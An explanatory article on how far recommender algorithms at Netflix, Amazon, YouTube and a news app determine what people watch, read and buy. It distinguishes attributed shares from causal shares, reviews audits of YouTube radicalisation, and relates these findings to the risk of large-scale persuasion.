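# How much of what people see is chosen by algorithms, and what that means for persuasion risk

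## What it means for an algorithm to choose what someone sees

A recommender system is software that predicts what a user will respond to and picks or ranks items accordingly. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s to suggest products, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies adopted the technique only in the 2010s, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Until 2016, Twitter users saw almost nothing but posts and reshares from accounts they followed. Recommenders now order the posts on Facebook, Instagram and X, fill the home pages of Netflix and YouTube, and supply nearly everything on TikTok's main page.

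Algorithmic selection is the wider term, covering every case in which a computer system, rather than the user or a human editor, decides which items a person sees or in what order. It also includes search rankings and chatbot answers. Published estimates of how much of what people read and watch is selected this way range from about a tenth to nearly all of it. Much of that spread comes from researchers measuring different things under similar names. Assessing the risk that software could sway opinion on a large scale requires knowing how much of what people see is already selected by software.

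### How a recommender works

Companies keep many details private, but the sequence of steps is known. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, reconstructed it from company blog posts, employees' academic papers, journalism and leaked documents, and found much the same design across platforms.

The process starts with every item the platform could show, potentially millions. Automated filters remove whatever breaks the platform's rules. Far too many items remain to examine closely, so a fast and fairly crude program cuts them to about 500 candidates. On a service built around following people, the candidates may just be the new posts from those people. On YouTube's home page, where any video is eligible, a smaller version of the main model that needs less computation selects the candidates.

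The system then ranks the candidates. For each one, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified formula from Thorburn and colleagues in which a like has a weight of 1, a comment 3 and a share 10. Expected viewing time also raises the score, while the probability that the post is clickbait lowers it, with a weight of 10.

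To see how such weights affect ranking, suppose, with invented numbers, that a user has a 20% chance of liking a cousin's holiday photo, a 2% chance of commenting on it and a 1% chance of sharing it. Leaving viewing time aside, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.36. An angry post about a parking scheme has a 5% chance of a like, 5% of a comment and 4% of a share, so it scores 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.60. The parking post ranks above the photo, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo. If the system also estimates a 5% chance that the parking post is clickbait, the post loses 0.50 and drops to 0.10. People at the company set the weights, and the system ranked the posts without anyone there picking either one.

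A final step adjusts the order, for example by penalising several posts in a row from one author. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), the commercial reason is that less variety may hold attention in the short term but spoil the experience over the long term. The user then sees the top of the adjusted list.

X has published parts of its code, so outsiders can compare this outline with a working system. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the 2025 version assembles a feed. The system gathers about 1,700 posts, discards any older than 48 hours, predicts 15 kinds of reaction to each remaining post, and mixes the top-ranked posts with advertisements and suggested accounts. Filters run before and after the ranking. The documentation for a newer version (X, 2026) lists blocks, mutes and reports among the predicted reactions,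 and these lower a post's score.

Whatever the user does next becomes training data. The model essentially works out how similar users reacted to similar posts, and Narayanan says the record of past behaviour is by far its most important input. He calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos. Each individual signal is poor. A person who stops at a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, hated it or, in one of Brown's examples, looked up because a spouse was talking. People also click on posts just because they are at the top. Narayanan reports that on most platforms, users engage with fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts. Predictions of how one person will react to one post are weak, and the system becomes powerful only across millions of people and posts.

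### Degrees of selection

Someone who types a newspaper's address into a browser chooses the source without an algorithm's help. A search engine ranks pages, but the user's query keeps the results within a fairly narrow subject. A chronological feed shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first, so the user chooses the sources and the time of posting determines the order. When those accounts share other people's posts, people rather than an algorithm select what to pass on.

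Once the platform reorders the same posts by predicted response, the user still picks the sources, but in practice the software determines which posts get read. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, so for the other 70%, a low rank had much the same effect as removal.

An algorithm chooses more of what someone sees when it inserts unconnected content, meaning posts from accounts the user has neither befriended nor followed. For example, a stranger's cooking video appears between two friends' wedding photos because a model predicted that the user would react to it. Autoplay goes further by treating inaction as consent to start the next video. When a chatbot answers a question, there may be no existing item to select, so the model composes the text and chooses the facts, their order and their emphasis.

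These cases are hard to rank by how much the algorithm chooses. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule has chosen the subject more exactly than someone scrolling through TikTok, but has no list of alternatives to pick from. Any estimate of how much algorithms choose depends on which cases are counted. Reordered posts from followed accounts are the most difficult case, because users did in a sense ask for them and spend so much time on them.

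Targeted advertising needs to be counted separately. Platforms place ads between posts, and Thorburn and colleagues note that a separate recommender picks them. Brown counts them as recommendations, which seems right, since software decides who sees which ad. But an advertiser wrote the message and paid for its delivery, so an ad has a human sender in a way that the stranger's cooking video does not. Most ads also appear alongside something else that the person came to see, so adding time spent on ads to time spent on the surrounding feed would count the same minutes twice.

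### Exposure, attributed share and causal share

Exposure means that an item appears in front of a person, whether or not they pay attention to it. A post they scroll past counts. Exposure is the easiest thing for a platform to log, but it is the weakest evidence of what the person took in.

The attributed share is the fraction of viewing, clicks or time that came through a recommendation or a ranked feed. Computing it requires assigning each view to a route. In a Netflix experiment, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*) classified the first play of each session as coming from recommendations, from a manual search, from a saved list, or from continuing something started earlier. They define recommendations as the titles on the home page, so a viewer who opens Netflix to watch a particular series and finds it there adds to the recommended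 total.

The causal share is the fraction that would not have happened without the algorithm. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, give the example of a shopper who goes to Amazon for winter gloves, notices a recommended hat on the same page and clicks on it. Counting clicks would attribute this one to the recommender, but someone buying winter gloves is probably interested in hats too, and might have searched for one a minute later. Sharma and colleagues call this correlated demand. It is common because recommenders work by finding things that the same people want. The researchers estimated that at least three-quarters of the recommendation clicks they studied would have happened anyway.

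An algorithm's causal effect also depends on what would replace it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates that viewing on Netflix would fall by 16% if the company replaced its current recommender with random recommendations, but by only 4% if it returned to the kind of algorithm it used ten years earlier.

For a whole day, the attributed share is a weighted average. If a person spends *m* minutes on an activity, and algorithms selected a share *s* of what they saw there, then

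attributed share = (*m*₁*s*₁ + *m*₂*s*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*s*ₙ) ÷ (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ)

The formula is simple, and people disagree only about its inputs. Leaving radio and print out of the denominator raises the result, and so does setting *s* to 1 for a feed that only reorders friends' posts.

In an invented example, a woman spends two hours online one evening. She types in the address of a newspaper and reads for 20 minutes. She then spends 30 minutes on a social feed that the platform ranks, 20 on posts from accounts she follows and 10 on posts from strangers. She opens a streaming service whose home page shows a series a friend told her about, and watches a 50-minute episode. Then she watches 20 minutes of short videos that start on their own. If the feed had been chronological, the home page a plain list and autoplay off, she would have left the feed after 25 minutes, looked up the series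 by name, and picked 13 minutes of other videos herself.

| Activity | Minutes | Minutes ranked or recommended | Minutes neither followed nor requested | Minutes lost without the algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper site | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Social feed | 30 | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Series episode | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Automatic videos | 20 | 20 | 20 | 7 |
| Total | 120 | 100 | 30 | 12 |
| Share of the evening | | 83% | 25% | 10% |

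Algorithms therefore chose 83%, 25% or 10% of her evening, depending on the definition, and all three figures are valid. The first is the attributed share under a generous rule, the second is the attributed share under a strict rule, and the third is the causal share.

The causal figure also leaves out substitution. The algorithms lengthened her evening by 12 minutes, but they changed what she saw for at least 30, because without them she would have filled most of that half hour with different posts and videos. The extra minutes may matter most to a company selling subscriptions or advertising, but the substitution matters more for persuasion. Algorithms can account for a small share of someone's time, in causal terms, and still have a large effect on what that person sees.

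### Four kinds of evidence

Company records are the most complete source, because a platform can log every item it displays and every route by which a user reached it. But the company decides what to count and what to publish. Narayanan, writing in 2023, knew of only two published studies by major platform companies on the effects of their own algorithms. Five of the six people who produced the Netflix estimates of 4% and 16% disclose that they worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it. Raw numbers can mislead even people inside the company. In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) warn their fellow Netflix staff that views and clicks reflect a title's position on the page as well as its quality, so a good title in a bad spot looks like a failure.

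An audit is an outside study of what a platform shows. Researchers may run test accounts that imitate users, or ask people to request their own records from a platform and hand them over, which is called data donation. The great advantage of audits is that they don't need the company's cooperation, but as Bekavac and Mayer put it, they establish that a system behaves in some way and not why. Reading X's public code doesn't fully solve this problem. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running system depends on something missing from the release. The missing pieces include the values X actually uses for its 30 ranking weights, which are all set to zero in the public code, so an outsider can list the reactions that X predicts but can't tell which ones it rewards.

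In a browsing panel, people let researchers log the pages they visit. Sharma and colleagues used one to follow the Amazon visits of 2.1 million users of a Microsoft browser toolbar for nine months. Amazon's web addresses contained a code for the kind of link that led to each page, so the researchers could separate searches from clicks on recommendations. Researchers can use panels of this sort to follow a person from site to site, which they can't do with a single platform's records. But these panels don't record what is on the screen. The toolbar captured addresses, not the items that a user saw and passed over, and it could not identify encrypted pages or anything outside the browser.

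Field experiments, which are randomised trials on people using a service as they normally do, are the only one of the four that measures a causal share directly. For 60 days in early 2025, Aridor and colleagues compared Netflix subscribers whose recommender stayed frozen with others who received each improvement as it came out, over 8.5 million people in all. Random assignment controls for correlated demand, because people who would have sought out an item anyway are split evenly between the groups. But an experiment measures only the difference between the conditions it compares. This one measures the effect of two months of improvements to a mature recommender, so it can't show what Netflix would be like without a recommender. Experiments also cost money and can annoy customers, and running one at scale usually requires the platform's cooperation.

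### Receiving a message and accepting it

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller linked exposure to persuasion by dividing attitude change into two steps: a person first receives a message, then accepts or rejects it. People receive a message only when they are "exposed to and comprehend" it (quoted in Magazinnik, *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*), and they do so more often the more they engage with the issue. At the second step, they tend to resist arguments that conflict with their existing leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict.

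People who follow politics closely hear most political messages, but they are well equipped to reject the ones they disagree with. Those who pay little attention would be easier to persuade, but they seldom hear the messages at all. A recommender could change this by showing political clips to people who would never have looked for them.

The number of people a message persuades is the number it reaches multiplied by the fraction of them it convinces. If a message reaches 2% of a population and changes the minds of 5% of those people, it persuades one person in a thousand. A message ten times as convincing that reaches a tenth as many people persuades the same number.

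In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, written twenty years later, Zaller (2012) still thought the core of his model was sound, but conceded that he had understated the opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape. He also took seriously the finding that voters often repeat their party's line in surveys but give it little weight when they vote. Surveys that show people accepting a message may therefore overstate its influence on their votes.

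Laboratory work tends to leave out the reception step. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that research on persuasive chatbots has concentrated on acceptance, with participants shown the message from the start, whereas political campaigns spend heavily just to get voters to pay attention.

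## Netflix, Amazon and news apps: recommended choices that people might have made anyway

The two most quoted figures about recommender systems are that they account for 75 to 80% of viewing on Netflix and 35% of purchases on Amazon. Both figures originally came from the companies themselves. They measure the share of choices attributed to recommendations, which includes choices people would have made anyway.

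### Where the Netflix figure comes from

Netflix was giving out a figure like this when it still rented DVDs by post. In January 2006 a *New York Times* article, excerpted in *The value of recommendations* (2006) on software engineer Greg Linden's blog, reported that the site had recommended roughly two-thirds of the films its subscribers rented. The article added that customers "might never have thought to consider" these films otherwise. The figure doesn't support that claim, because a site that recommends hundreds of films to each subscriber will have recommended many that the subscriber already meant to rent.

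Amatriain and Basilico (2012) wrote in *Netflix Recommendations*, a post on Netflix's engineering blog, that 75% of what people watched came from some sort of recommendation, which could mean hours, titles or sessions. The 80% figure comes from *The Netflix Recommender System*, in which Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) wrote that the company's recommender "influences choice for about 80% of hours streamed" and that the other 20% came from search. In 2018 a Netflix team lead told QCon SF, a software conference, that the share was over 80%.

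Aridor and colleagues write that recommendations drive about 80% of the 97 billion hours that people watched in the first half of 2026, which would be about 78 billion hours. The 97 billion figure comes from a July 2026 shareholder letter, but they cite the 2015 paper for the percentage, so this newest version of the claim is less current than it looks.

The 80% figure depends heavily on what "influences choice" covers. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt divide all viewing between search and the recommender, and their recommender includes the Continue Watching row, which lists programmes the member has already started. If someone opens Netflix for the sixth episode of a drama and plays it from that row, that viewing apparently counts towards the 80%, even though she chose the drama weeks ago. Zielnicki and colleagues, in later Netflix research, don't count that row as a recommendation. If much of the 80%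 is people continuing a series, recommendations prompt a far smaller share of new choices.

Any attributed share also rises when the recommender gets better at predicting what people were going to watch anyway. If a system always put the programme a viewer had come for at the top of the page, its attributed share would be 100%, but it might only save viewers some typing without changing what they watched.

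Still, the Netflix home page probably matters. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt cite consumer research suggesting that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, having looked at 10 to 20 titles. The American catalogue has about 7,000. A viewer with no particular programme in mind is therefore unlikely to find a title that isn't on the first screen or two.

### Amazon's 35%, of sales or of page views

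The Amazon figure can be traced to December 2006, when *35% of sales from recommendations* (Linden, 2006) quoted the journalist Matt Marshall: "Amazon says 35 percent of product sales result from recommendations." Marshall was writing about a start-up, and the quoted sentence doesn't explain how Amazon counted. Linden, who had worked at Amazon, recalled that personalisation was responsible for well over 20% of sales when he left in 2002, so 35% four years later is at least believable as an internal count.

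*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) later attributed 35% of Amazon's page views, rather than its sales, to recommendations, citing a 2013 article from the consultancy McKinsey. The two shares can differ a good deal, because people look at many things they never buy, and a recommendation may be better at getting someone to look than to buy.

Outsiders can check page views but not the sales figure. In browsing records from September 2013 to May 2014, Sharma and colleagues found that about 30% of visits to Amazon product pages came through recommendations of all types. The share fell to about 25% over the winter holidays, perhaps because people were shopping for particular presents. It was just under 30% for books and more than half for shoes and clothing. So 35% is also plausible for page views, although the earliest known version of that figure was about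 sales.

### Using surges in traffic to find the clicks that recommendations caused

To estimate how many of those clicks the recommendations had caused, Sharma and colleagues looked for days when a product suddenly became popular. Suppose a television presenter mentions a pair of gloves, and far more people than usual visit the gloves' Amazon page and see a recommendation there for a hat. If the programme did nothing to interest them in hats, the recommendation caused any extra clicks it received.

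The researchers needed cases where interest in one product jumped while interest in the products recommended beside it stayed flat. Many surges in interest don't meet that condition. When the writer George Saunders promoted his book *Tenth of December* on *The Colbert Report* in January 2013, some of the people who then visited its Amazon page clicked through to his older books. But the appearance may well have made viewers curious about Saunders in general, and some would have searched for the older books anyway.

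The researchers had records of 23.4 million visits to 1.38 million products. They counted a surge when a product's visits on one day reached five times its median, five times the previous day's total and five times the average of the previous week, with at least ten different visitors. They found 4,774 surges. They then checked the direct visits to each recommended product, which came from searching or browsing. They discarded cases where these visits had varied over the week by more than 30% of the size of the surge, which left 4,314.

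An invented example, with numbers chosen to match the study's averages, shows the calculation.

| | Ordinary day | Day of the surge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the gloves page | 100 | 1,100 | +1,000 |
| Direct visits to the hat page | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Clicks from the gloves to the hat | 12 | 42 | +30 |

The causal click rate is the extra clicks divided by the extra visits:

causal click rate = 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3%

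Applying that rate to an ordinary day gives the number of clicks the recommendation causes when there is no surge, and dividing by the actual clicks gives the causal fraction:

causal fraction = (3% × 100) ÷ 12 = 3 ÷ 12 = 25%

Someone who only counted clicks would credit the recommendation with all 12, but 9 came from shoppers who would have found the hat anyway. Sharma and colleagues estimated a causal rate of about 3% and a causal fraction of about a quarter across the surges they studied.

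About 30% of product page views across Amazon came through recommendations. If a quarter of those views happened only because of the recommendations, and people would have reached the other pages anyway, then recommendations caused about 7.5% of all views, which the researchers give as roughly 8%.

This estimate depends on the assumption that steady direct traffic to the hat means steady interest in it. But viewers who already wanted a hat might click on the recommendation instead of searching. Their interest wouldn't show up in the direct visits, so the method would count their clicks as caused by the recommendation, and the true fraction would be lower than a quarter.

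Other errors push the estimate the opposite way. If shoppers had come for a discount on the gloves, the products recommended beside them would look expensive, and fewer people than usual would click. The researchers checked past prices for 30 of the surging products by hand and saw no noticeable change. They also acknowledge that requiring steady demand tends to select products with rather dull recommendations, which lowers the click rate.

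On balance they regard a quarter as an upper limit, mainly because each surge tests one recommendation at a time, on a site where shoppers expect to find others. If Amazon removed all of them, people would presumably search harder. But the causal fraction comes from a single list, "Customers who bought this also bought", which was the same for every visitor to a page. Extending it to all of Amazon's recommendations is a guess, and extending it to personalised recommendations on other sites is even more uncertain.

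### What changed when companies altered the recommendations

A randomised trial avoids the assumption about steady demand. Sharma and colleagues compare their 8% with a 2012 trial on a Latin American shopping site that randomly assigned 600,000 users to receive recommendations or go without them for a month. Those who received them viewed 5 to 9% more pages. The agreement is encouraging, but some of it may be luck because the sites and recommenders were different.

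The Netflix trial compared a frozen recommender with one that kept improving. Aridor and colleagues found that subscribers with the improving version watched 0.37% more hours, which is about 27 seconds more a day for someone who watches two hours. These subscribers also played 1.2% more distinct titles, and the share of their sessions that began from a recommendation was 0.5% higher.

The improvements had more effect on which titles people saw and watched. Recommendations moved away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly towards moderately popular ones, while the least popular half of the catalogue hardly gained. On a standard index of concentration (the sum of the squares of every title's share), recommendations became 5.7% less concentrated, but viewing became only 1.2% less concentrated. Subscribers could still search for the big hits or pick them from the rows that still showed them,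 and many seem to have done so.

The best evidence on a larger change is the statistical model by Zielnicki and colleagues. For each title, they compare the probability that a person watches it when the system has recommended it to them with the probability that an average subscriber watches it with no recommendation. The gap is large, and the model divides it into three parts. Selection accounts for 51.3%, because the system recommends titles to people who were already more likely to watch them. Another 6.8% is the effect that a place on the page would have on anyone. The remaining 41.9% is targeting, meaning that the people the system picks respond more strongly to the recommendation than an average subscriber would.

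So nearly half of the gap is causal, well above the quarter of clicks at Amazon, though the two fractions measure different things. Yet the same model predicts that recommending the same popular titles to everyone would reduce total engagement by only 12%, compared with 16% for random recommendations. Both results can hold because a subscriber who never sees a particular thriller on her home page is much less likely to watch it, but will probably watch something else.

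Subtracting 16 from 80 doesn't give the share of Netflix viewing that would have happened without recommendations, because the 80% is a share of hours, whereas engagement in the model is the chance that a subscriber plays anything on a given day. The random version also keeps a full home page and leaves the row for resuming a programme unchanged. Zielnicki and colleagues think their estimates are probably too low, because subscribers who kept seeing bad recommendations would stop trusting them.

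Netflix tested the model against a real experiment. For five weeks, it showed some categories of title more often and others less often to eight groups of about a million users each. The predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. That is a strong result for changes about as large as those in the company's routine tests, but predicting what people would watch from a home page of random titles means extrapolating far outside that range.

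### One list in a news app

Readers can reach an article in a news app by many routes, and a company's records of its recommendations may cover only one of them. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) analysed records from January to June 2026 for a mobile app that generated personalised lists of articles. For 11,440 clicks, the records held a list for the same reader on the same day. Only 11.29% of these clicks, about 1,290, were on articles in the list.

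Some matches would happen by chance, since an app puts the day's big stories on many people's lists. Park therefore calculated how often the clicked article would have appeared in a list of the same length drawn at random from all the articles on anyone's list that day, and got 9.13%. The actual lists included the clicked article 2.16 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 4.37), a difference of about 250 clicks in six months.

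This result doesn't measure the recommender's quality, because the 11,440 clicks include those made anywhere in the app, whether or not the list was on the reader's screen. Of all the clicks that Park could match to an article, 65.4% came through headline sections and 14% through category pages. If readers rarely opened the list, it would score badly even if they clicked on half of its articles each time. The records show which lists the system generated, but not which ones appeared on a screen or whether a reader saw the list before or after clicking.

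Algorithms may also have selected some of the articles behind the other 89% of clicks. Software may have ranked the home feed or the headline sections, and the list records wouldn't capture that. The 2.16 points also don't measure the share of clicks that the lists caused, because nobody withheld the lists from a random group of readers. A person who clicked on a listed article might otherwise have found it among the headlines.

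Readers clicked on a narrower range of subjects than the lists recommended. The most common category made up 37% of the recommended articles but 69% of the clicks. Part of that difference arises because most people click on very few articles, which can't cover many subjects. When Park compared equal numbers of recommendations and clicks for each of the 251 readers with the fullest records, the top category's share was still about 7 percentage points higher among the clicks.

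## YouTube: how much viewing follows from recommendations

YouTube's closest equivalent to Netflix's 80% comes from Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, who said on a panel at the CES trade fair in January 2018 that recommendations drive more than 70% of watch time. CNET's *YouTube's AI is the puppet master over most of what you watch* (2018) reported the figure the same day, at first wrongly as 75%, and corrected it five hours later. CBS News' *CES* (2018), a copy of the uncorrected story, still gives the wrong figure.

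Mohan probably meant 70% of viewing time. CNET described the figure as a share of the time people spend watching, and Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own* (2018) contrasted it with viewing that starts from a search. But Cheddar, which interviewed him around the same time, wrote of 70% of "viewed content", which could mean views. None of these reports explains how YouTube counted. If someone searches for a guitar lesson and then lets three more videos play, those three presumably count as recommended. It's less clear whether a new video counts if they click on it and it comes from a channel they subscribed to years ago.

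That case could be a large part of the total. In a 2021 blog post, YouTube named two main places where recommendations appear: the home page, which mixes personalised suggestions with subscriptions and news, and the "Up next" panel beside a playing video. Todd Beaupré, a senior director at the company, said in September 2026 that people watch their subscribed channels through that panel more than anywhere else. The separate subscriptions feed is quite small by comparison, according to an account of his interview in the marketing trade publication PPC Land (2026). So some of the 70% may well come from people watching channels they chose themselves, much as the Netflix figure includes people continuing a series.

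Mohan also said that the average session on a phone lasted more than an hour because of recommendations. He offered no comparison with viewers who had no recommendations, so the 70% is the share of viewing attributed to recommendations, not a measure of how much viewing they caused.

### Earlier counts and newer formats

YouTube did little recommending at first, and by the company's own account, most viewing in 2008 came from searches and from links people shared on other sites. Zhou, Khemmarat and Gao (2010), in *The impact of YouTube recommendation system on video views*, found that search was still the largest source of views overall, although the list of related videos was the main source for most individual videos. Both can be true because a few hits get most of the views. Castaldo, Frasca and Venturini (2022), in *On Online Attention Dynamics*, cite an early study in which the top 10%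 of videos had nearly 80% of all views, so the total mostly reflects how people found those videos.

*Recommender systems in industrial contexts* (2012) reports that personalised recommendations produced 60% of clicks on YouTube's home page in 2010, and puts their share of the site's whole audience at about 24%. Mohan's 2018 figure is about three times as high, but it presumably includes the "Up next" panel and measures time, whereas the 24% covers only personalised suggestions on the home page. Recommendations probably became more important over those years, but the increase can't be calculated from these two figures.

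YouTube doesn't seem to have published a newer percentage. The 2021 post says only that recommendations drive more viewing than subscriptions or search, and Beaupré gave no share in 2026. In the meantime, the company added Shorts, a feed of brief vertical videos that users swipe through. Shorts now average 200 billion views a day, according to YouTube (2026). TVREV's *Tube Trends* cites an estimate by the analytics firm Tubular Labs that videos under a minute made up 77% of all views in 2025, up from 70% in 2024. EMARKETER's *YouTube discovery rises as shorter attention cuts ad potential* reports that Metricool, which sells social media tools to marketers, attributes 61% of unpaid views to the Shorts feed, 11% to subscribers and 9% to search.

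These are shares of views, and a Short doesn't take long to watch. If 77 of every 100 views lasted half a minute and the other 23 lasted eight minutes (invented lengths), the short videos would take up 38.5 of 222.5 minutes, or 17% of the time. Views have also been easier to collect since August 2026, when YouTube began counting them from the first frame in every format. The Shorts figures are therefore weak evidence of whether the 70% of watch time has gone up.

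Mohan (2025) announced in *From the YouTube CEO* that televisions had overtaken phones as the main device for watching YouTube in the United States, measured by watch time. Beaupré says people on the sofa don't want to pick up the remote every five or ten minutes to choose again. They could be letting more videos play automatically, or watching more long programmes they chose on purpose. Shorts also work differently on television. PPC Land describes rows sorted by category on the home screen, so a viewer can pick comedy or sport before the videos start. Mohan's 70% is still believable, but it is nearly nine years old, and YouTube has changed a great deal since then.

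### What test accounts find

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that YouTube "appears to constantly up the stakes", offering ever more extreme videos to hold attention. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, call this escalation a "rabbit hole" and distinguish it from a "filter bubble", where the system keeps offering more of what a person already likes. The videos in a filter bubble need not become more extreme.

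Much of the early evidence came from researchers who followed recommendations from video to video. Ribeiro and colleagues mapped 349 channels in 2020 and found that people who commented on milder fringe channels were more likely to comment later on "alt-right" ones. They also found that recommendations linked the fringe channels to alt-right ones, but none led directly from mainstream news to the alt-right. Similar studies multiplied afterwards, mainly because YouTube's data service made them easy. That is no longer the case, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025). *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of research on YouTube and problematic content, counted seven studies of extremist content, six of which implicated the recommender. In one, a user could get from an anti-extremism video to an extremist one in two clicks.

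The largest audit, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon and colleagues, 2023), used 100,000 automated accounts. It trained accounts on videos of a particular political slant and then followed the recommendations. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average slant of the videos offered to the very left accounts went from −0.75 to −0.79 as they followed more recommendations. For the very right accounts, it went from +0.77 to +0.79. Both groups were offered videos that matched their slant from the start (a filter bubble), but following recommendations moved the average only a few hundredths of a point further toward the extreme (a rabbit hole). Liu and colleagues add that the slant scores were based on the Twitter accounts that had shared each video, which may be unreliable for videos that few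 people shared.

An automated account shows what YouTube recommends, but it has no preferences and clicks as programmed, so it follows suggestions that a person would ignore. People overlook even suggestions meant for them. Beaupré described a viewer who seemed to be missing a creator's new videos, although the logs showed that YouTube had recommended them 19 times. Researchers may also train an account on extreme videos, giving it a viewing history that hardly any real person has.

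A deeper problem is that an audit that records only what a person sees when following recommendations can't show whether the recommendations made that person's viewing more partisan. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, explain this with two hypothetical people who are identical except that one only clicks on recommendations and the other ignores them. If both end up watching the same large number of partisan videos, the recommendations are partisan, but they haven't made the first person's viewing any more partisan than it would have been without them.

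Audits from 2026 mostly address narrower questions, which test accounts are better suited to answer. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) examines YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. An automated program opened YouTube in a browser without cookies, played a random news video, let autoplay choose four more, and recorded 20 recommendations at each step. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) used computers in Kyrgyzstan, with browsers set to Kyrgyz, to collect what YouTube offered on the home page, in search, in the sidebar and through autoplay. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation* (2026) describes a test of whether reading news on other sites affects what YouTube shows. Each automated browser visits 20 articles from one political or misinformation category, then returns to the YouTube home page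 to check for changes.

Such designs are good for learning what a newcomer is shown in a given country, or whether YouTube uses a given kind of data, but they are a poor guide to what a regular viewer sees. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found in their own trials that recommendations respond differently to viewing history when the user is logged out.

### What real viewers watch

Browsing panels record what people actually watched. An earlier panel study, *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020), found that viewers of far-right videos were a small and stable percentage of YouTube's news audience, although they watched more than the average news viewer. It also found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused this viewing. On average, people didn't watch more radical videos as the months passed or as a session went on.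 Those who watched them tended to visit similar material on other websites, and often reached the videos through links on those sites.

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) combined viewing records with surveys of 1,181 Americans in 2020. A small group with high racial and gender resentment accounted for much of the viewing of "alternative" and extremist channels. These people often subscribed to the channels or followed links from elsewhere, while non-subscribers rarely saw recommendations for such videos and rarely followed the ones they saw. Still, 9.2% of participants in a browser plug-in study described in *Systematic review* had watched at least one video from an extremist channel.

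When people watch channels they subscribe to, both their own choice and the algorithm can play a part. A person who subscribes to an extremist channel has chosen it, but YouTube then recommends the channel's new videos, and the person may watch more of them as a result. The panel data also don't show how the subscriber first found the channel, and Liu and colleagues point out that it might have been through a recommendation.

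In a 2021 post, YouTube said that "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, got most of their views from sources other than recommendations of channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. YouTube began demoting these videos in 2019 and says their American watch time from such recommendations fell by 70%, a figure unrelated to Mohan's 70%. It put borderline viewing from recommendations at well below 1% of consumption. People were already watching over a billion hours of YouTube a day in 2018, so even 0.1% of viewing would be more than a million hours a day.

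The 2019 demotion makes the older argument difficult to settle, because nobody outside the company can rebuild the earlier system to test it. Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, and Chen and Nyhan's team collected data in the same year, after the demotion. Tufekci's warning could have been right about the earlier system even if later studies find little sign of a rabbit hole.

### Bots that copy a real person

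A 2023 study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined panel data, which don't show what would have happened without the viewer's own choices, with test accounts, which have no real viewer. The researchers used the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022, from a panel run by the ratings company Nielsen. From the heavier YouTube users, they drew sequences of 120 consecutive videos. About 66% of these histories were almost entirely centrist and only 1.12% were mostly far right, so the researchers oversampled the far-right histories. The final sample had 125 histories, 32 centrist and 93 far right.

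For each history, four automated accounts logged in and watched the same first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. Then they watched different videos.

| Bot | What it watched after the 60th video |
|---|---|
| Control | The real person's next 60 videos |
| Up next | The first video in the sidebar, every time |
| Random sidebar | A random choice from the top 30 in the sidebar |
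| Random home page | A random choice from the top 15 on the home page |

The researchers gave every video the political score of its channel, with zero as the average and positive numbers to the right. They then subtracted:

user's preference = slant of the control bot's videos − slant of the recommendation-following bot's videos

Suppose a far-right viewer's next 60 videos average 0.20 and the "up next" bot's average 0.12. The gap is +0.08, so the viewer's choices were further right than the recommendations. If the recommender had been pushing the viewer to the right, the bot's average would have been higher than the viewer's and the gap negative.

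The gaps were positive for all three rules. They were small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right material in the history. Each extra far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so 20 more would widen it by 0.04 to 0.06, a sizeable difference given that the scores have a standard deviation of 0.08. Home page recommendations were the most moderate, followed by the top video in the sidebar and then the rest of the sidebar. The gap hardly changed as the bots watched more videos, so there was no sign of a rabbit hole. Results were similar for far-left viewers, and when the most committed far-right bots subscribed to their three favourite channels.

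A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when someone's viewing does. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 moderate ones. On the home page, a few remained after 90, and they lasted longer for the bots that had started with 120 videos.

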